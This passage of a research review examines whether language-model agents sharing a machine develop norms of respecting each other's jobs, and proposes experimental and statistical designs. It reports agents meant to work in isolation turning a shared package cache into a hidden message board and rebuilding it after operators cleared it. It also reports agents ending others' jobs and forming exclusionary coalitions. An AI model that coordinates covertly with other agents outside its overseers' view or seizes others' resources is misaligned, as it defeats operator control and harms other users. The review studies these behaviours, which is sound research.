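An agent can't keep a promise it has forgotten, and it has little reason to make one to a partner that will forget it too. The researchers tested the effect of memory by removing GLM-5.3 agents' memory of earlier rounds. The share of rounds in which agents formed coalitions fell from 27% to zero, and the agents also stopped returning favours, staying loyal to a coalition and protecting their reputations.

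The instructions explain part of this result. Agents without memory were told not to refer to earlier rounds, which alone rules out citing an old favour or a past record of honesty. The fall in new coalitions is more informative, since an agent can propose a future arrangement without mentioning the past. But these agents were also told to reason only from the current round, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

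*SCARCE* concludes that lasting agreements need memory that carries over from one task to the next. The published figures support a narrower claim, because they compare memory across rounds with no memory. Agents with memory formed coalitions within the first task, when they had no earlier task to remember. An agreement can't survive into the next task without some record of it, but the study does not measure how much of the effect comes from carrying that record over.

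Remembering can also destroy agreements. After each task, an agent received a written report on its performance, which was supposed to list strategies that had not led to a finished program and advise against reusing them. No model finished a program in the first task, so agents had reason to blame their agreements for failures that may simply have come from the difficulty of the work. A GLM-5.2 agent told another that, according to both their reports, "rotation deals and late positions destroyed our deadlines". In later rounds, ties between particular agents weakened and bids rose. The researchers acknowledge that the reports may have contributed to this.

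When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of exchanges in which they made or cited rules that applied to everyone rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third, but it fell from 48% to 37% when bids were fixed. The researchers suggest that agents with revisable bids learned that endless bargaining gained them little and relied instead on rules they already had.

Agents can also keep a shared memory outside their own contexts. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation turned a shared package cache into a message board. *SCARCE* recounts, from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, that they invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files and pressed one another to honour earlier commitments. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and that the agents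 eventually rebuilt it.

### Budgets, outsiders and group size

To see whether wealth gives an agent lasting priority, the researchers gave one agent 500 more credits than the others. The table shows how often that agent won first place in the rounds it entered.

| Credits left | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 84% |
| One third to two thirds | 25% | 33% (three rounds) |
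| Less than one third | 11% | 53% |
| All rounds | 34% | 73% |

The rich GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily at first and then fell behind, while the rich Luna agent kept its advantage and rarely ran low. In both models, average bids rose from the first task to the last when budgets were unequal and fell when budgets were equal. Grafen and later modellers expected inequality to undermine respect for those who already hold a resource. Here agents could fight only through their bids, and inequality made them compete harder on price.

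Agents with little time left did not behave like Grafen's desperadoes. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid 101 credits on average, compared with 46 for those with time to spare. By the third task, they bid 70, compared with 225 for the others. Some withdrew after working out that they could no longer finish. A window on the machine is worth almost nothing to an agent with a few seconds left, whereas a desperado still has much to win.

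Some coalitions harmed agents outside them. The judges recorded an exclusionary coalition when an agent gave a place to its partner over others with similar requests and in a similar position. This happened in 2% of rounds with Opus 5, 3% with Kimi K3 and 6% with GLM-5.2. A norm of respect for claims would give an outsider's claim as much weight as a partner's, so these agreements depart from it even when the partners keep every promise. The researchers have not established whether the agents' agreements improved results overall, or whether agents would punish another agent for breaking its word.

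Every *SCARCE* experiment used five agents, so the paper provides no evidence about the effect of group size. Agreements between particular agents, like dominance relationships, should become harder to maintain in larger groups because there are far more pairs. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the share of changes that agents merged fell as groups grew from 10 to 80, most steeply for the two older models. No agent in that experiment had to give up a resource, so the result is evidence only about coordination in general.

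### Voting on a rule or copying the successful

Agents can come to share a rule by deciding on it together or by imitating whoever does well. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares the two in societies whose agents fish from a shared lake. The agents do not know exactly how their effort affects their later catch. After fishing, they can punish others at some loss to themselves and read how some of their peers fared. They can also propose rules and vote on them, and every agent then receives the winning rule word for word. A society lasts until the fish stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds pass.

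Societies with neither voting nor information about peers survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Information about peers alone raised this to only 17.6 rounds, while voting alone raised it to 27.1. When agents started with selfish attitudes, societies with voting alone survived for 38.2 rounds. Societies of GPT-4o agents survived for only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32.3 for the other models.

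The researchers suggest that agents sometimes imitated peers whose success was short-lived. The same could happen on a shared machine. An agent that ends another's job finishes its own task at once and looks successful, while the damage appears in someone else's results. If others copy it, more agents will end each other's jobs. Voting has another advantage in this study, because the winning rule is sent to everyone and the society's memory of it does not depend on any one agent.

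The rules in these societies limit how much each agent may catch, and no agent holds a particular fish. The study is therefore evidence about how agents come to share a rule, but only indirect evidence about whether they would respect another agent's hold on a resource. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each condition had only ten runs. Where fish grew back quickly, some societies of smaller models that began with altruistic rules caught too little and starved.

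## Telling a learned norm from obedience, fear and habit

An observer can't tell why agents leave each other's jobs alone just by watching them do it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) makes this point about language models that contribute to a common fund. Generous agents may share expectations about what is right, hope for better treatment or imitate one another, and populations with these different motives look the same until something changes. To find out why agents hold back, an experimenter therefore has to change something and see whether they still do.

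On a shared machine, the main things that can be mistaken for a norm are fear of the holder, obedience to an operator, and habit. An agent with a habit yields whatever the other agents do, because of a disposition it brought with it, usually from training. The table shows what to expect from each if an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Learned norm | Fear of the holder | Obedience | Habit |
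|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap who arrives first | The winner changes | The stronger agent still wins | Depends on the instruction | The winner changes |
| Remove the guard or the holder's power to retaliate | Restraint lasts if others punish thieves | Restraint ends once agents notice | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts |
| Delete the instruction | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts | Restraint ends | Restraint lasts |
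| Add a newcomer that takes | Residents punish it, and it earns less than they do | It robs weak holders and avoids strong ones | Residents hold back and let it profit | Residents hold back and let it profit |
| Make ownership labels wrong at a known rate | Agents follow labels until these become too unreliable | Agents go by who the holder is | Agents follow labels at any error rate | Agents follow labels at any error rate |
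| Start with challenger-wins | Challengers keep winning | The stronger agent wins | Depends on the instruction | Agents drift back to letting holders win |
| Raise the resource's value above the cost of conflict | Restraint ends | Restraint lasts only if holders usually win | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts |

These changes test the four conditions for a norm. Swapping the order of arrival and corrupting the labels show whether an agent's behaviour depends on the claim. Adding a newcomer shows whether the pattern extends beyond the agents that formed it, and whether an agent gains by breaking the rule. Raising the resource's value shows whether agents follow the rule because it is their best move, and disarming the holder shows whether they hold back when nobody defends the resource. The other two changes concern where the restraint came from.

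A habit gives the same results as a norm in the first three rows, which are also the easiest tests to run. An experimenter who only swaps the order, disarms the holder and deletes the instruction could therefore mistake a habit for a norm.

### Making the changes properly

Challengers that yield out of fear will keep yielding after holders lose the means to defend, until they learn of the change. Suppose a reinforcement learner has learned that fighting a holder earns −3 hours on average. Once holders stop defending, each taking earns 4 hours, but with a step size of 0.1 the agent needs six takings before it values fighting above yielding, which is worth zero. If it explores by fighting in only 5% of its contests as challenger, six takings require about 120 contests. An experimenter who stopped after 50 would mistake leftover fear for a norm. Language-model agents can learn of the change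 from a message.

To test for obedience, the experimenter has to give the instruction for a while, then delete it and keep the same agents running. Xie and colleagues instead included a request to spare existing work throughout some runs and omitted it from others. With the request, the share of runs in which agents dealt with a conflict on their own fell by 6.73 percentage points, and the share in which they referred it to someone else rose by 4.87. The request therefore had some effect while it was present, but the experiment doesn't show whether any effect would last after it was deleted. The experimenter should also check the agents' notes, because an agent that copied the instruction into a file still has it.

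Muralidharan and colleagues ran a version of the newcomer test. Twelve agents played in groups of four, and after 10 or 20 rounds the researchers replaced four of the twelve with agents whose prompts set the acceptable contribution at half the prevailing level. After a replacement at round 20, the gap between the newcomers and the rest nearly closed within five rounds. After one at round 10, part of the gap remained, so the pattern seems to have been more robust when it had lasted longer. These newcomers were open to persuasion, though, and a newcomer that keeps taking regardless of what the others do would be a harder test.

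Experimenters need to give a newcomer time to learn the rule. The models in *NormGym* could sometimes correct themselves after being punished, but learned little from seeing others punished. A newcomer may therefore take several claimed resources before it learns the rule, even if all the residents follow it.

Corrupted labels distinguish learning from habit most clearly when fights do little harm. In the earlier example with $C = 5$ and a 20% error rate, agents that respond to payoffs escalate in 37.5% of contests where they believe they are the challenger. Agents acting from obedience or habit should never escalate in those contests.

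If the processor's value rises to 12 hours and losing a fight still takes away 10, a challenger gains 1 hour on average by fighting. Taking an undefended job gains 2 hours, even if a sanction of 10 is certain. Agents that still hold back are not following a convention, because each would do better by breaking it. An operator might prefer such agents, and could produce them by building in a penalty for violations, as Oldenburg and Tan did. Their restraint would then depend on the designer rather than on what the agents expect of one another.

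Those expectations are also part of the definition of a norm, but asking about them can change them. Muralidharan and colleagues asked agents after each round what others typically contributed and what was acceptable, and the answers became part of the agents' context for the next round. Adding these questions raised contributions in all four models they tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) avoided this problem in some of their questioning by keeping the questions and answers out of the agents' history and memory. An experimenter can do the same by copying an agent, questioning the copy and discarding it.

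### An experiment with eight agents

One experiment on the shared processor can include all seven changes. Eight language-model agents have separate accounts and tasks, and any account can stop any job. Lee and colleagues recommend letting researchers adjust each of a platform's rules separately, and warn that strict rules can suppress the behaviour under study. The platform should therefore start with no rule about whose job may run.

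In every contest, the experimenter draws two agents at random, makes one the holder and uses the same payoffs as before, $V = 4$ and $C = 10$. The experimenter doesn't let agents choose their opponents because Foley and colleagues found that choosing partners favors challengers. Any witness may give up half an hour to impose a loss of 10 on an agent that took a claimed processor. With the earlier figures, a witness gains by doing this only in groups of eight or fewer.

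In half of the contests, the holder is present and can defend its job. In a quarter, the holder is offline but its job is still running. In the remaining quarter, nobody has a claim: a leftover process still occupies the processor, but the record shows that its owner has released the processor. Ending this process gains the challenger the same 4 hours as ending a live job and requires the same command, so that the comparison doesn't also reflect how easy the processor was to take in each case.

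The main measure is how often agents take an unclaimed processor minus how often they take a claimed one while its holder is offline:

$$R = P(\text{take} \mid \text{unclaimed}) - P(\text{take} \mid \text{claimed, holder offline}).$$

If agents take 95% of unclaimed processors and 10% of claimed ones, $R$ is 0.85. An agent that takes everything scores zero, and so does a timid agent that takes nothing, though the timid agent would look perfectly respectful if the experimenter counted only thefts. When labels are wrong at a rate $e$, an agent that follows them perfectly takes a share $1-e$ of the unclaimed processors and a share $e$ of the claimed ones, so it scores $1 - 2e$, or 0.8 at an error rate of 10%.

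A population that follows challenger-wins also scores about zero, since challengers take both kinds of processor. The experimenter therefore needs to record how often holders defend their jobs, which they rarely do under challenger-wins but usually do among agents that fight over everything.

Each population runs under one of three memory conditions:

| Memory | What agents can build up |
|---|---|
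| None: every contest starts with an empty context | Nothing, so any restraint is habit or obedience |
| Private notes on the agent's own contests | Fear of particular agents, and expectations based on its own experience |
| A common log of who held, who took and who punished | Reputations and expectations that reach agents who were not involved |

The instructions should be the same in all three, unlike in *SCARCE*, where only the agents without memory were told not to mention earlier rounds. Reinforcement learners store experience in their parameters, so for them the equivalent of having no memory is to switch learning off.

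Once a population has settled, the experimenter can save it and apply each change to a separate copy. Only the reverse start needs new populations. With another 1,500 contests after each change, every agent would be the challenger for a claimed processor about 140 times, enough for old fears to wear off.

### Counting populations, not encounters

Suppose one population settles on holder-wins, and holders win 980 of the next 1,000 contests. If the contests were independent, this would be overwhelming evidence that such agents favor holders. But all eight agents learned from the same early contests, and a few lucky wins for challengers in those contests could have led to 980 wins for challengers instead. The experimenter has seen only one population settle, and counting the contests as 1,000 independent results is a mistake that *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls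 pseudoreplication, or having "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The remedy is to count the units that start afresh under independently drawn conditions, which here are whole populations.

Agents that talk to each other are not independent, even if each has its own context. Zheng and colleagues gave eight copies of one model private briefs and had them discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. In each of two scenarios, their answers shifted about 0.92 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked. Agents that reasoned alone for as long showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from generating text rather than from talking with others. A larger average shift also doesn't prove that agents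 in one group shift together. The stronger reason for counting groups rather than individual agents is that each agent's messages become part of what the others learn from.

Their analysis is a good model for the processor experiment. In one scenario, each of the eight populations that talked shifted more on average than any of the five that did not. There are 1,287 ways to choose eight populations out of thirteen, so a result this extreme has a probability of 1/1,287, or 0.0008, if talking makes no difference. With three populations in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so even a perfect separation, counted in both directions, has a probability of 0.10. With five in each group, that probability falls to 0.008.

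The same reasoning shows how many populations it takes to find out which convention agents favour. If holder-wins and challenger-wins are equally likely, the probability that $n$ populations all end alike, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

For five populations this is 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. For six it is about 0.03, and for ten about 0.002. One exception among ten raises it to about 0.02, and two exceptions to about 0.11.

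Ten populations may still be too few to detect a real preference. If each population has an 80% chance of settling on holder-wins, the chance that at least nine of ten do so is only 38%. With 30 populations, 21 that end alike are enough to pass the limit, and the chance of reaching that number with the same preference is 94%. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs for a simulated technology forum, partly because chance interactions can make otherwise identical runs turn out differently. Oldenburg and Tan used 13 runs per condition, a number they calculated by assuming a large effect.

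An even chance is the right comparison only if neither side starts with an advantage, which is another reason to draw opponents at random.

### What earlier experiments tried

Earlier experiments made some of these changes, though usually for other purposes.

| Experiment | One result | What it did | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues' orchard | The only agent with a beam drove the others out of a region | Gave the beam to one agent, and ran the game without beams | Disarming a holder after the others had learned to stay away |
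| The Territory games | Aggressive opponents often invaded their neighbours | Added agents trained to take | A holder that claims walls but never defends them |
| Fabbri and colleagues' contests between people | Random colours coordinated people worse than possession did | Reassigned roles every round, with 79 separate groups | Holders that cannot fight back, and newcomers |
| Foley and colleagues' hosts and visitors | Random partners led to an even split between the conventions | Put every agent in both roles and let either convention win | Misread roles, disarmed hosts and newcomers |
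| Oldenburg and Tan's marked land | Agents agreed to keep off others' land in about 4 of 13 runs | Left land undefended, and tested rules with newcomers | Agents with no built-in motive to comply |
| Xie and colleagues' ClashBench | Agents displaced the holder in 44.5% of runs | Used holders that could not retaliate, and varied the instruction | Memory, repeated contests and holders that respond |
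| Anthropic's three agents and one program | Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs | Let agents fight for four hours, in 120 groups per model | A newcomer, and a winner that can no longer defend itself |
| *SCARCE* | Coalitions formed in 27% of rounds with memory and in none without | Removed memory and varied budgets | Any chance to take the machine, newcomers and punishment |

None of these experiments corrupted ownership labels at a known rate, started a population in the challenger-wins convention, or made the resource worth more than the cost of conflict. *Avoiding the bullies* came closest to the third by making fighting more rewarding for high-ranked agents, and its simulated convention then collapsed.

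The unit of analysis must also be different for ClashBench, because its runs are separate and don't form populations that can be counted. Many runs share a case or a model, and 30 runs of the same case are weaker evidence than one run of each of 30 different cases.

### Learned or remembered

If ten populations of language-model agents all settled on holder-wins, we could reject the hypothesis that holder-wins and its opposite were equally likely, but we could not conclude that the agents had learned the rule from one another. Models are trained on a great deal of text about owners and thieves, and a habit they shared from that training would also lead every population to the same rule. If agents learned an arbitrary convention from their own contests, about half the populations should settle on each rule, with near-complete agreement within each population. For language models, a split between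 populations is therefore better evidence of learning than every population settling on the same rule.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents in one experiment may have been acting out published findings. In that experiment, pairs of models earned points for choosing the same word, and whole populations came to share one. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Fewer foresaw that everyone would end up with the same word. A model that recognises a game when asked may not rely on that knowledge while playing, but the results would look the same either way.

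Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accepted that training data could hinder some experiments but maintained that populations of models can still organise themselves, in ways that depend on the model. They had also argued in the original study that every word earned the same points, so no strategy was best in advance. That argument answers part of the objection, because knowing about coordination games could explain why agents agree but not which word they agree on. It doesn't apply to possession, because human writing strongly suggests that the holder should win.

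An experimenter can restore the symmetry with an unfamiliar resource. Suppose two agents need the same slot on an invented device, and the screen shows one the made-up word "zel" and the other "mib". The payoffs are the usual ones, but the agents have read nothing to suggest that zel should give way to mib. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises work, since a model can still recognise the structure of a game, and they suggest inventing an entirely new one. Recognising the structure does little harm in this case, because the agents still don't know which word should get the slot.

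*NormGym* takes a similar approach with 50 arbitrary norms, 11 of them about dividing a contested resource, such as the order in which agents may claim seats. A newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then apply it in new situations. The strongest of seven models finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. The researchers also told one model the norm, to separate failure to learn a rule from failure to follow it. Because the resident agents follow a script and the environment supplies the punishments, the benchmark does not test whether a population can create a norm.

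Success with an invented device would show that agents can learn a convention, but their respect for possession might still come from the text they were trained on. A direct test is to start a population in the reverse convention, where challengers win. If six of the eight agents start by letting challengers win, payoffs alone should lead the other two to do the same. If the population switches to letting holders win, habit has outweighed the payoffs. The experimenter can then vary how many agents start by letting challengers win until the population is equally likely to settle on either convention. Without any habit, that number should be about four, so a result of seven would indicate a strong habit of deferring to holders.

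A note saying that challengers always win might work as an instruction, so it would be better to establish the reverse convention with scripted agents that follow it, and then replace them one by one with ordinary newcomers. If challengers still win after the last scripted agent has gone, the agents are sustaining the rule themselves. Each newcomer should play contests of its own before the next one arrives, because the models in *NormGym* learned little by watching. Otherwise, an early return to holder-wins might only show that the newcomers had not yet learned the reverse rule.

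The condition without memory gives an estimate of how much agents respected claims before the run began. Suppose that agents without memory take 95% of unclaimed processors and 57% of claimed ones, so $R$ is 0.38, and that $R$ rises to 0.85 when agents share a log. The difference of 0.47 would have developed during the run. Reinforcement learners that start with random parameters provide a second comparison, because they have not been trained on any text. If they split evenly between the two conventions while language models under the same payoffs always let the holder win, the language models' preference for holders must come from their training.
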